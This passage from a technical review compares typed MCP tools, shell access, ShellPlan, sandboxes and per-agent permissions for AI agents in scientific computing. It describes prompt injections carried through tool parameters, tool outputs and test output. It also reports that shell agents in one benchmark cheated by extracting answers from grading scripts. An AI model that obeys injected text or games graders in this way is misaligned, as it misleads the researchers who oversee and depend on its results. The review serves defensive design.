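This line is convenient because it works for any program, but it also turns every field the model invents into an option. If the wrapper ignores unknown fields instead, the scientific results may be wrong. For example, a model might add `min_quality: 30`, receive an unfiltered alignment and report that it had removed the unreliable reads.

### Declared sets that aren't enforced

All 1,856 tools that Shi and colleagues examined had an input schema, because the protocol requires one. In their separate collection of 53 known flaws, 43 (81%) involved an input that reached a dangerous operation without an adequate check. A schema by itself is therefore weak evidence of safety. Parameter descriptions for 77% of the tools included some limit on the parameters' use, but a server doesn't enforce its descriptions.

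Declaring an input's type may restrict it very little. Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text, declared the page's address as a string, and its code checked only that the string wasn't empty. An attacker could use it to read pages on the server's own network. The developers then accepted only web addresses and rejected private network addresses, but a user pointed out that the check could still be bypassed. Padilla reports a similar flaw in `epwforge`, a document server, which its developers fixed with a list of approved sites. Such a list limits the tool more, but the developers don't have to anticipate every way of writing a private address.

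A schema, however strict, gives no protection unless code enforces it. FastMCP, a popular Python library for writing servers, converts compatible values to the declared type by default, so the text `"10"` becomes the number 10. It checks requests against the exact JSON Schema only in an optional strict mode. Pydantic's *Strict Mode* describes the same default in Pydantic, which FastMCP uses. The conversion is usually harmless if the wrapper puts the converted value in the command, since a converted number is still a number. If the wrapper checks the converted value but builds the command from the original request, the command contains a value that was not checked.

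The schema that a client sees can also differ from the rules that the server applies. According to FastMCP's TypeScript documentation, an author can advertise one schema and validate against another. If the library can't translate the server's rules into JSON Schema, it advertises an untyped object and prints a warning. The model then makes more failed calls, but this is safe because the server still applies its rules. Advertising a strict schema that no code enforces is dangerous, because a reviewer may approve it. Padilla notes that reading the schemas of `epwforge` and similar servers wasn't enough to find their flaws, which required sending requests to the running servers.

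He and colleagues want the protocol to require allowlists, maximum lengths and permitted characters. They report that command injection, path traversal and remote code execution account for two thirds of the flaws in their dataset. Such a rule would make tool authors write some validation, but the protocol can't determine what a valid sample label is, so a pattern that accepts everything would satisfy the rule, just as it satisfies Perl's taint mode.

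### Values that travel further

Even after a direct launch, a remote login or a job scheduler may parse a value a second time. The label may also reach a shell after the run, if `demoalign` copies it into the header of `aligned.sam` and another laboratory's script later pastes it into a shell command. The pattern reduces this risk by excluding semicolons, dollar signs and line breaks, but a space or apostrophe would still cause problems in such a script.

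The later interpreter can be a language model. Padilla found that `frootai`, a server that calls a model, inserted text from a tool parameter into that model's instructions. The developers' patch escapes the characters that mark the template's sections. This stops a value from imitating a section boundary, but the model still reads the value in the same sequence as its instructions. Such a parameter can't fully satisfy the third premise, so the author has to limit what the server's model can do.

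Microsoft suggests running servers in containers without a shell or other system utilities. Hidden attempts to start a shell then fail, which enforces part of the premise while the program runs. In such a container, LAMMPS couldn't run a line through `system`, though its built-in command for deleting directories would still work. However, many scientific packages are partly shell scripts and would also fail.

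### Programs that read instructions

The fourth premise concerns the program, so checking the wrapper's code can't establish it. For `demoalign`, the wrapper's author has to confirm that the program stores the label as text and doesn't expand it into a file name or a command. Limiting the reference to two known files removes one source of doubt, but the reads still come from an outside file. A flaw in how `demoalign` parses that file could allow code to run, as happened in ImageMagick and ExifTool.

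If the role is a script or configuration file, the premise may be false, as it is for LAMMPS scripts. The premise is also true only of a particular version of the program, because developers can add commands to an input language, as OpenFOAM's developers have. An author can install one specific version and repeat the review before upgrading.

### Valid calls and authorised calls

All four premises can hold even when the agent sends `ds_9b02`, which belongs to another research group's patient. The identifier is valid, the command has the right structure, and `demoalign` treats the file as data. The conclusion covers only what the computer executes, not whether this user is allowed to have the result.

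Model Context Protocol warns that on a server with user accounts, an identifier is "a name, not a capability". The server should check the caller's permission on every call, which is why `find_dataset` takes a `user` parameter. Without that check, replacing paths with identifiers would stop callers from reaching arbitrary files but not from reading one another's datasets. On a server without accounts, anyone who has the identifier can use it, so the specification advises making it long, random and short-lived. Such an identifier works much like Hardy's capabilities, except that a model may copy it into a message or a log.

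Permitted calls can also do harm. An agent can submit the same permitted alignment a thousand times and fill the disk, which is one reason the specification requires servers to limit the rate of calls. It can also align a person's reads to the mouse genome, which is a valid and authorised call that produces a normal-looking file. The wrapper could compare the reference with the species recorded for the dataset, but scientists sometimes align reads to another species on purpose, so a warning might be better than a rejection.

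The server's result can also carry a prompt injection to the model, for example in the names of reads from a stranger's file. The specification requires servers to sanitise outputs, but no filter can reliably recognise every sentence that might steer a model. Returning only an identifier and a few counts leaves much less room for an injection.

### Typed tools in particle physics

*HEPTAPOD* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the fullest descriptions of a scientific interface of this kind. Its example is a search for a hypothetical particle called a leptoquark. FeynRules converts a physicist's theory into a form that MadGraph can use to simulate collisions, and Pythia then simulates how the products of each collision develop. Other tools reconstruct the particle's mass.

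Each HEPTAPOD tool is a Python class with two kinds of field. The agent fills in the runtime fields, such as the number of events to simulate. The surrounding software fills in the state fields, such as the location of the workspace, and the agent can't see them. Before the tool's own code runs, Pydantic checks the runtime fields against their types and returns a structured error if one doesn't fit. Some services that run language models can force the model's output to match a schema, but HEPTAPOD doesn't rely on this, so the check still works with a different model.

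State fields support the first premise. A tool that runs FeynRules needs the paths to other software, and Menzo and colleagues give these paths as an example of a state field. If a program's path were a runtime field, the agent could choose which program to run.

The main inputs are harder to secure. The physics programs take their settings from text files called run cards, and the agent passes a card's path as a string. Menzo and colleagues favour run cards because a researcher can read, save and approve them. But a MadGraph card is a list of commands, and FeynRules loads its model file in Mathematica, whose language can start other programs. FeynRules then produces a directory of Python files for the next stage. Checking a file's path doesn't prevent the code inside it from running.

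HEPTAPOD also replaces placeholders on the cards with file paths from the call, so the agent doesn't have to edit the cards. But each path then becomes part of text that another program will parse, so the tool should reject any path that contains a line break, even if the file is inside the workspace.

The agent also has general tools for running shell commands and Python, so the typed tools don't limit what it can execute. In the published example, it first lists the files with a shell command and finishes by writing Python code for a graph. Users can approve individual calls, and the tools check paths to confine the agent to its workspace. Menzo and colleagues leave operating-system isolation to future work.

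The test measures whether the agent completes the leptoquark analysis. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, succeeded in seven of ten runs with the physics tools and in none of ten with only the general tools, even though it received working instructions for starting each program in the general-tools runs. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, but with only ten runs, the true success rate with the physics tools could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

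Much of the gain came from shorter calls. Without the physics tools, the model had to send whole scripts as JSON text and produced malformed JSON in nine of the ten runs. Menzo and colleagues expect stronger models to gain less. None of the runs included a hostile run card or file name.

### Limits on a microscope

Range checks are easier to justify when the values are physical quantities. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a server with 30 tools for operating electron microscopes. The server's schemas declare each argument's type, unit and permitted range, and reject unknown fields. For example, the stage that holds the specimen may tilt from −80 to +80 degrees, and an exposure may last from a millisecond to a minute. Some rules check several numbers together, such as the requirement that a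 selected region lie inside the image.

In one test, a user told the agent to tilt the stage to 95 degrees, and the model sent that value. The server rejected it without contacting the microscope software, and the agent reported the error and proposed a smaller angle. The server would have rejected the value however the user had phrased the request, which a warning in a tool's description can't guarantee.

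dos Reis and Dravid call this "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". A tilt of 70 degrees is within the range but may be wrong for a particular specimen, and a permitted exposure may destroy a delicate one. They describe three further layers: physical interlocks on the instrument, an operator's approval for risky actions, and the facility's own rules on who may do what.

The server passed all 120 tests that don't involve a language model, including 22 tests of the schemas. A small local model passed 12 to 15 of another 15 tests, depending on the run, and failed when it performed steps in the wrong order. The tests show that the server applies its rules correctly to the cases its developers thought of. Because every test used a simulated microscope, they don't show whether the ranges suit a real instrument.

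The security model is deliberately minimal. When a manufacturer's software accepts commands only from inside its own process, the server reaches it through a small program called a bridge, which accepts commands from any program that connects to it. By default, only programs on the same computer can connect. Any of them could bypass the schemas by sending a command directly to the bridge, so the argument also depends on the instrument having no other route to it. Similarly, an agent with a shell could bypass schema validation by running `demoalign` directly.

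### Templates for cluster jobs

On a shared computing cluster, an agent that writes its own job scripts can name a queue that doesn't exist or request far more time than it needs. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that computing centres offer job templates as tools instead. Staff would write and test the script, and the agent would fill in a few typed fields.

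For `align_reads`, the template could be the job script `align.sh` from earlier, which receives its values as arguments. The wrapper would perform the same checks as before and then launch this vector:

```python
["sbatch", "--partition=short", "--time=02:00:00",
 f"--chdir={folder}", "/srv/jobs/align.sh",
 call.label, REFERENCES[call.reference], reads_path]
```

The agent can't choose the queue, the time limit or the script. It receives a job number and has to wait, perhaps for hours. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore recommend software that suspends the agent and resumes it when the job finishes. They also recommend containers with fixed contents, quotas, allowlists and a record of every job, because jobs from agents give attackers a new route into a cluster.

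The server checks the user's permission when it submits the job, but someone may withdraw that permission or replace the file before the job starts. A centre that handles patient data might repeat the check at the beginning of the script.

Kuznetsov and colleagues propose these templates but do not test them. A related design, *HydroMind* (2026), gives an agent fixed commands for reading river-basin data, training models and computing their accuracy, and automatically records the settings of each run. The underlying general agent can already edit files and run programs, so the commands make its work easier to check but do not restrict it.

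### What the reliability tests measure

The largest reported benefit of restricting an agent to prepared tools comes from *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (Zhou, Qian and Leung, 2026). The paper's system, ESFlow, offers 24 tools for analysing simulated rivers and land surfaces. The model writes a list of steps instead of analysis code, and ESFlow checks each step against the tool catalogue before running any of them. Six models attempted each of seven tasks four times with the tools and four times by writing Python freely.

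With the tools, more than 80% of the runs succeeded, compared with about 5% for free code. The more worrying result is the rate of silent failures, in which the program finishes but gives a plausible wrong answer. These made up about 16% of the free-code runs, and about 40% after the models had up to three chances to repair programs that crashed. The rate stayed low with the tools. The repairs had often removed the error message but left a wrong result. Similarly, a model that rewrites a rejected value until a validator accepts it could end up with a value that is valid but wrong.

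The comparison probably favours the tools, because a run counted as successful only if its final numbers matched a hand-made reference workflow bit for bit. Freely written code that used a different but equally defensible method would have failed. But some of the errors were real. One program ignored the fraction of each coastal grid cell that was land, which shifted its averages by 1% to 2%.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciAgentGym*, found a smaller benefit from 1,780 typed tools in four sciences. GPT-5 solved 41.3% of the tasks with the tools and 32.3% without them. With tools, its success rate fell from 58.8% on the shortest tasks to 34.6% on the longest, so valid individual calls didn't ensure a correct sequence. The gain isn't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' result, because this study compared tools with reasoning alone rather than with freely written code.

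Neither study tested security. Reliability tests use values from ordinary tasks, so they can miss a value that an attacker chooses to violate the interface's assumptions. An interface could complete every scientific task and still have an `extra_options` field that lets a caller overwrite files. Even if `align_reads` resisted every hostile label, it could be useless to a scientist who needs the rat genome.

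A security test would call `align_reads` directly with values that break each premise: undeclared fields, labels with line breaks or leading hyphens, another user's identifier, and damaged read files. On Linux, `strace` can list every `execve` request that a process and its children make. The list should contain `demoalign` and any helper programs the wrapper's author expects if the call is valid, and should be empty if the call is rejected. It wouldn't show code that ran inside `demoalign` itself, as C++ from a case file does in OpenFOAM, so the author still has to read the program's documentation and limit what the process can reach.

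## Typed tools compared with open shell access

An agent limited to `align_reads` can't help a scientist who needs the rat genome. An agent with a shell could download the genome, run `demoalign` on it and pipe the result into a program that counts the reads on each chromosome, even if nobody had planned for that combination. The most serious objection to structured interfaces is that developers have to foresee every operation and write, test and maintain a tool for each one.

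A catalogue of tools also takes up space in the model's input. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* that the agent software resends the tool descriptions with every request, because a model retains nothing between requests. A shell needs only one short description, since the model learned about common programs during training. This advantage is smaller for a laboratory's own aligner, whose manual may not have been in the model's training data.

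The researchers had seven agents perform the same six operations on a GitHub repository. In 13 paired comparisons, using a server with 44 tools cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as using the command line, so a tool catalogue can be expensive but doesn't carry a fixed penalty. The choice of agent made a more consistent difference. Even with no tool server attached, the five agents that support MCP cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two that don't.

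### When the catalogue lacks a tool

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, make the strongest case for shell access. They gave four models 729 tasks on three business platforms. Agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents with a catalogue of MCP tools completed 33% to 39%. In one task, which was to order a tablet computer, the agent with the catalogue found the product but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket.

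The number of tools mattered less than what they could do. On ServiceNow, GPT-5.4 completed 18.5% of the tasks with 83 specialised tools and 77.0% with the terminal. On ERPNext, it completed 62.8% with only seven tools, which could create, read, change or delete any type of record, and 70.0% with the terminal. General tools carry a greater security risk, because an agent that can change any record has far more authority than one that can only order a tablet.

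Bechard and colleagues used existing tool servers without extending them, and attribute the poor results to the tools those servers offered, not to MCP itself. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, isolated the effect of the interface by giving agents the same permitted actions as either typed tools or text commands. Neither form was consistently better across six models and three simulated environments. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 20.1 with typed tools and 56.7 with commands on household tasks, but 64.4 and 59.5 on shopping tasks. Much of the terminal's advantage on the business platforms therefore probably came from the wider range of actions it allowed.

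### Five interfaces on the same tasks

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, compared five interfaces:

- **Typed tools:** the agent calls tools from a fixed catalogue, one at a time.
- **Shell and typed tools:** the agent has both.
- **Shell:** the agent has only Bash or a similar shell.
- **Shell with saved tools:** the agent can save scripts it has written and reuse them in later tasks.
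- **Restricted programs:** the model writes Python code that can call the catalogue's tools, including in loops, but has no other way to act.

The researchers tested each interface with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two sets of tasks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, where agents use shared services and exchange messages with simulated coworkers. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each cell in the table lists the figure for Opus 4.8 first and GPT-5.5 second. The score includes credit for partly completed tasks.

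| Tasks | Interface | Score (%) | Fully solved (%) | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Typed tools | 44.9 / 45.3 | 24.1 / 25.3 | 1.20 / 0.66 |
| | Shell and typed tools | 67.2 / 66.3 | 50.0 / 47.7 | 0.55 / 0.60 |
| | Shell | 69.4 / 67.1 | 50.6 / 47.7 | 0.37 / 0.56 |
| | Shell with saved tools | 67.1 / 66.4 | 47.7 / 45.4 | 0.35 / 0.61 |
| | Restricted programs | 52.9 / 45.1 | 29.9 / 24.1 | 0.64 / 0.54 |
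| APEX-Agents | Typed tools | 41.1 / 39.8 | 24.2 / 23.3 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| | Shell and typed tools | 47.2 / 45.5 | 29.8 / 29.6 | 0.60 / 0.42 |
| | Shell | 48.5 / 44.6 | 30.0 / 28.3 | 0.48 / 0.40 |
| | Shell with saved tools | 46.9 / 45.9 | 28.3 / 29.2 | 0.50 / 0.44 |
| | Restricted programs | 40.1 / 37.8 | 22.3 / 20.6 | 0.61 / 0.48 |

Agents with only a shell scored about 25 points higher than agents with typed tools on TheAgentCompany and 6 points higher on APEX-Agents, and they used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Adding typed or saved tools to the shell made no detectable difference to the score. More than 90% of calls in the shell-only setup combined commands or used features such as pipes and loops, so the agents were using flexibility that a catalogue of typed tools lacks.

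Restricted programs, in which a model combines catalogue tools, cost less than separate tool calls in all four comparisons. They scored 3.5 points higher on TheAgentCompany and 1.5 points lower on APEX-Agents, though the APEX-Agents difference could be due to chance. They therefore recovered little of the shell's advantage.

The size of that advantage depends partly on the tool catalogue. TheAgentCompany didn't come with typed tools, so the researchers wrote 60, which covered the operations relevant to the tasks but not everything the shell could reach. The gap was smaller on APEX-Agents, where they used the benchmark's existing 20 tools. The tasks may also explain the smaller gap, since APEX-Agents tests professional analysis, which depends more on judgement than on moving data between services.

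The main safety finding was that agents with a shell cheated during development, without any injected instructions. Some extracted answers from the grading scripts in TheAgentCompany's public repository, and others read the simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. An agent in a laboratory might similarly copy a published result instead of running the calculation.

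Mak and colleagues didn't test any attacks, so their scores don't measure how often a hostile file could make a shell agent run a harmful command. They recommend the shell alone where arbitrary code can run in isolation, and restricted programs where security or compliance rules require a fixed catalogue.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in Earth system analysis, using tools that suited the analyses they tested. A catalogue of tools can work well if its designers know which analyses scientists will repeat, but it is much less useful for a task they didn't foresee.

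### Constraining tools or only the files between stages

Particle physicists have tried several degrees of restriction. Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, a paper by several of HEPTAPOD's developers, classify 31 agent systems by what the agent may write:

| Type | Systems | What the agent writes | What scientists still have to check |
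|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 12 | Code and commands | Every new piece of code |
| Structured handoff | 7 | Code and commands, with a fixed format for files passed between stages | Every new piece of code |
| Fixed backend | 4 | Commands or settings for established software | Settings and the combination of steps |
| Typed tools | 8 | Calls to declared functions | Arguments and the combination of steps |

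A structured handoff might require the alignment stage to produce a JSON file with a sample label and a read count. This requirement catches a missing field but not an incorrect read count. It also doesn't limit what the agent's code does before it writes the file, or stop the next stage from pasting the label into a shell command.

Restricting the agent to typed tools lets scientists test an operation once and reuse it. They still have to check how the agent combines operations, because a schema can declare that a mass is a number without specifying its unit or frame of reference. Menzo and colleagues propose machine-readable contracts that would record such conventions and detect incompatible steps, but their field has no shared system of this kind yet.

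The paper recommends free-form code while a method is still changing and a fixed interface once it is established. This is a sensible rule for deciding which tools to build, although the paper argues for it without testing it. The paper also suggests giving the agent only the tools needed for its current task, to save context space. Under this rule, the experimental stage needs the most security protection, because the agent is running code that nobody has reviewed.

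### ShellPlan

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes ShellPlan, a middle course between typed tools and open shell access. It lets an agent write commands in a restricted version of Bash's language but runs them without a shell. Li tested eight production coding agents and found that all of them approved some commands whose effects broke the policy the agents were meant to enforce. ShellPlan is designed to prevent the checker from interpreting a command differently from the software that runs it.

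Suppose an agent wants a list of the distinct labels in a file and writes `sort labels.txt | uniq`. ShellPlan handles the command in four steps:

1. It parses the line once and compiles it into a typed plan. If the line uses a feature outside the restricted language, ShellPlan asks a person for approval instead of running it.
2. It checks every program in the plan against the user's policy and a specification of the options and operands that the program may receive.
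3. It replaces variables and file-name patterns with their values, then checks the resulting arguments again.
4. It starts each program directly through `execve`, using the plan it has just checked.

For this command, the plan looks roughly like this:

```
pipeline
├─ sort    operand: labels.txt
└─ uniq    no operands
```

The specifications list what a program may receive, so they avoid the main weakness of a denylist. For example, `uniq` may have at most one operand, so an agent can't use it to overwrite a file. Correct parsing alone isn't enough, since an early version of ShellPlan without these specifications still allowed 32 of 55 test cases in which a permitted program had a forbidden effect.

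Li proves that ShellPlan launches only programs in the approved plan, apart from a few fixed checks of its own, and never passes any part of the agent's command to a shell. A second proof limits which files the programs can write and which other programs they can start. It applies only if every program in the plan has a specification and two assumptions hold:

- **Trusted surroundings:** the installed programs, inherited environment variables and configuration files outside the project are trustworthy.
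- **Accurate specifications:** each program behaves as its specification says, including how it interprets its options.

The second assumption resembles the requirement that `demoalign` treat its label as data. Li tested 1,213 options and found no disagreement about whether an option takes the next word as its value. This is good evidence, but only for the versions tested.

### What ShellPlan blocked and what it cost

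ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack cases under its read-only policies. Li also gave each of ten models nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks. Four of the harmless tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve commands, so after a refusal the model had to find another way or fail.

| Protection | Successful attacks (of 90) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 60) | Unsupported-syntax tasks completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks (of 100) |
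|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 |
| A language model that judges each command | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 |

Most of the drop from 93 to 74 completed harmless tasks came from tasks that requested unsupported syntax. The six strongest models completed all 60 of their harmless tasks without ShellPlan and 56 with it. The four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 to 18 because they were less able to rewrite a rejected command. ShellPlan's checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, while the judging model took about six seconds.

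Zero successes in 90 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The 4,174 cases are a broader test, but they are fixed, so an attacker could look for flaws they don't cover. Manual reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security flaws, which Li corrected. A review of the final version found one more, involving an unusual arrangement of links in a project's files when ShellPlan had permission to write there.

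ShellPlan would also interrupt some real work. Li replayed recorded sessions from coding agents, and in one group ShellPlan allowed 343 of 456 read-only steps. In another it allowed none of 108, because every command began with `cd`, which changes the working directory and isn't supported. About 90% of the refusals were due to `cd` or to `nl`, a line-numbering program that had no specification, and both gaps look fixable.

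A command that ShellPlan accepts can occasionally give the wrong output. In one test, Bash printed `test=hello world`, but ShellPlan printed only `test=` because it didn't pass on the output of an earlier program. In science, this kind of error is more worrying than a refusal because an agent could mistake the incomplete output for a real result.

ShellPlan's threat model doesn't cover reading confidential files or overloading the computer. Its second proof also excludes programs such as `pytest`, which tests Python software by running the project's own code. None of the 20 core utilities with specifications is a scientific program. To add `demoalign`, a laboratory would have to learn how the program interprets its arguments, just as it would to write a typed wrapper. But once the specification existed, agents could connect `demoalign` to `sort` or `uniq` without anyone writing a new tool.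 A specification for LAMMPS would be less useful, because approving the name of an input script doesn't make the script's `shell` lines safe.

### Limiting a shell with a sandbox

A sandbox's limits apply to whatever command the agent runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the operating system applies these limits to every program that a sandboxed command starts, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. If the agent starts LAMMPS in the sandbox, a command in the input script runs under the same restrictions as LAMMPS. This is the main advantage over argument checks, which can't control an embedded interpreter once the program has started.

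The sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. A command that can read a private key and contact any server can send the key away. A command with no network access may still be able to change a file that another program uses to connect later. Claude Code's sandbox normally lets commands write only to the working directory and contact only approved domains. However, it lets them read most of the computer by default. A researcher could add these project settings to hide the home directory except for the current project:

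```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user sets `failIfUnavailable` to `true`. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. An MCP server that offers `align_reads` runs outside it and needs its own sandbox. Anthropic publishes software that can provide one. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that a sandbox is effective only if all the relevant effects pass through it.

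Other agents have different defaults. OpenAI says Codex uses an operating-system sandbox on the user's computer and turns network access off by default. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares eleven coding agents as of July 2026, lists no sandbox for Mistral Vibe and an optional one for Claude Code. *SideKernel* (2026) reports anecdotally that most users of coding agents run no sandbox. A recommendation to use the shell "where execution can be isolated" therefore often requires users to set up the isolation themselves.

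Some operations, such as submitting a job to a shared cluster, need access that the sandbox shouldn't have. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it. A laboratory could give an agent a shell inside the sandbox for exploring a copy of the laboratory's data, and a typed tool outside the sandbox for submitting approved jobs. The tool would hold the cluster password and check every request, so the agent would keep most of the shell's flexibility without receiving the password.

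### Giving each agent fewer permissions

A sandbox usually applies the same limits to everything an agent does, but different parts of a task need different access. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, propose a system called CapScope for tasks that several agents share. It works as follows:

1. Before any agent opens a project file, a language model reads the user's request and a list of the file names, and proposes the permissions the task will need.
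2. Ordinary code checks the proposal and fixes it as the maximum for the whole task.
3. When the main agent delegates a step, CapScope gives the new agent only permissions within that maximum.
4. CapScope checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

For example, one agent might have permission only to run a project's tests, and another to edit the source code. If the test output contains a prompt injection meant to trigger an edit, the agent reading it cannot make one. This reduces the confused deputy problem, because the agent that reads untrusted text no longer has all of the user's authority.

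The researchers tested CapScope on five small Python repairs, with harmless markers in place of real damage. Each condition had 75 runs:

| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| General rules against dangerous actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope, with a policy for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

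CapScope reduced successful injections far more than a shared policy did, and agents completed the same number of repairs with either. Runs with CapScope took longer, partly because agents often retried actions it had blocked. The test used one small model, so the exact rates may not apply to stronger models or to longer tasks.

The three remaining injections succeeded because an agent had more permission than its step required. The hostile text can sometimes influence how the main agent describes a step, and therefore which permissions it requests. CapScope also reads file names before it sets the maximum, and Bouras and colleagues didn't test hostile names. This remains an open risk for scientists who work with other people's datasets.

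Permission to run a test program is also permission to run the project's code, which could change files without making another tool call for CapScope to check. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend using a sandbox as well.

### Damage inside the limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage that failure could do. Sandboxes and narrow permissions mainly reduce the damage. A command can still corrupt any results it has permission to change, so a laboratory should make its original data read-only and check the new results.

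Data can also leave through an approved connection. Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the requested site's name but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that approving a broad domain such as `github.com` can let data out. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), Anthropic revised its designs after failures, including some through permitted network paths. Anthropic also tells Cowork users that isolating Claude's code doesn't limit what Claude can do through connected e-mail accounts and documents.

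Some damage may happen only after the agent has finished. A command inside the sandbox can write to the project folder, so it can add a line to an analysis script there. If a researcher later runs that script from an ordinary terminal, the added line runs with all of the researcher's permissions.
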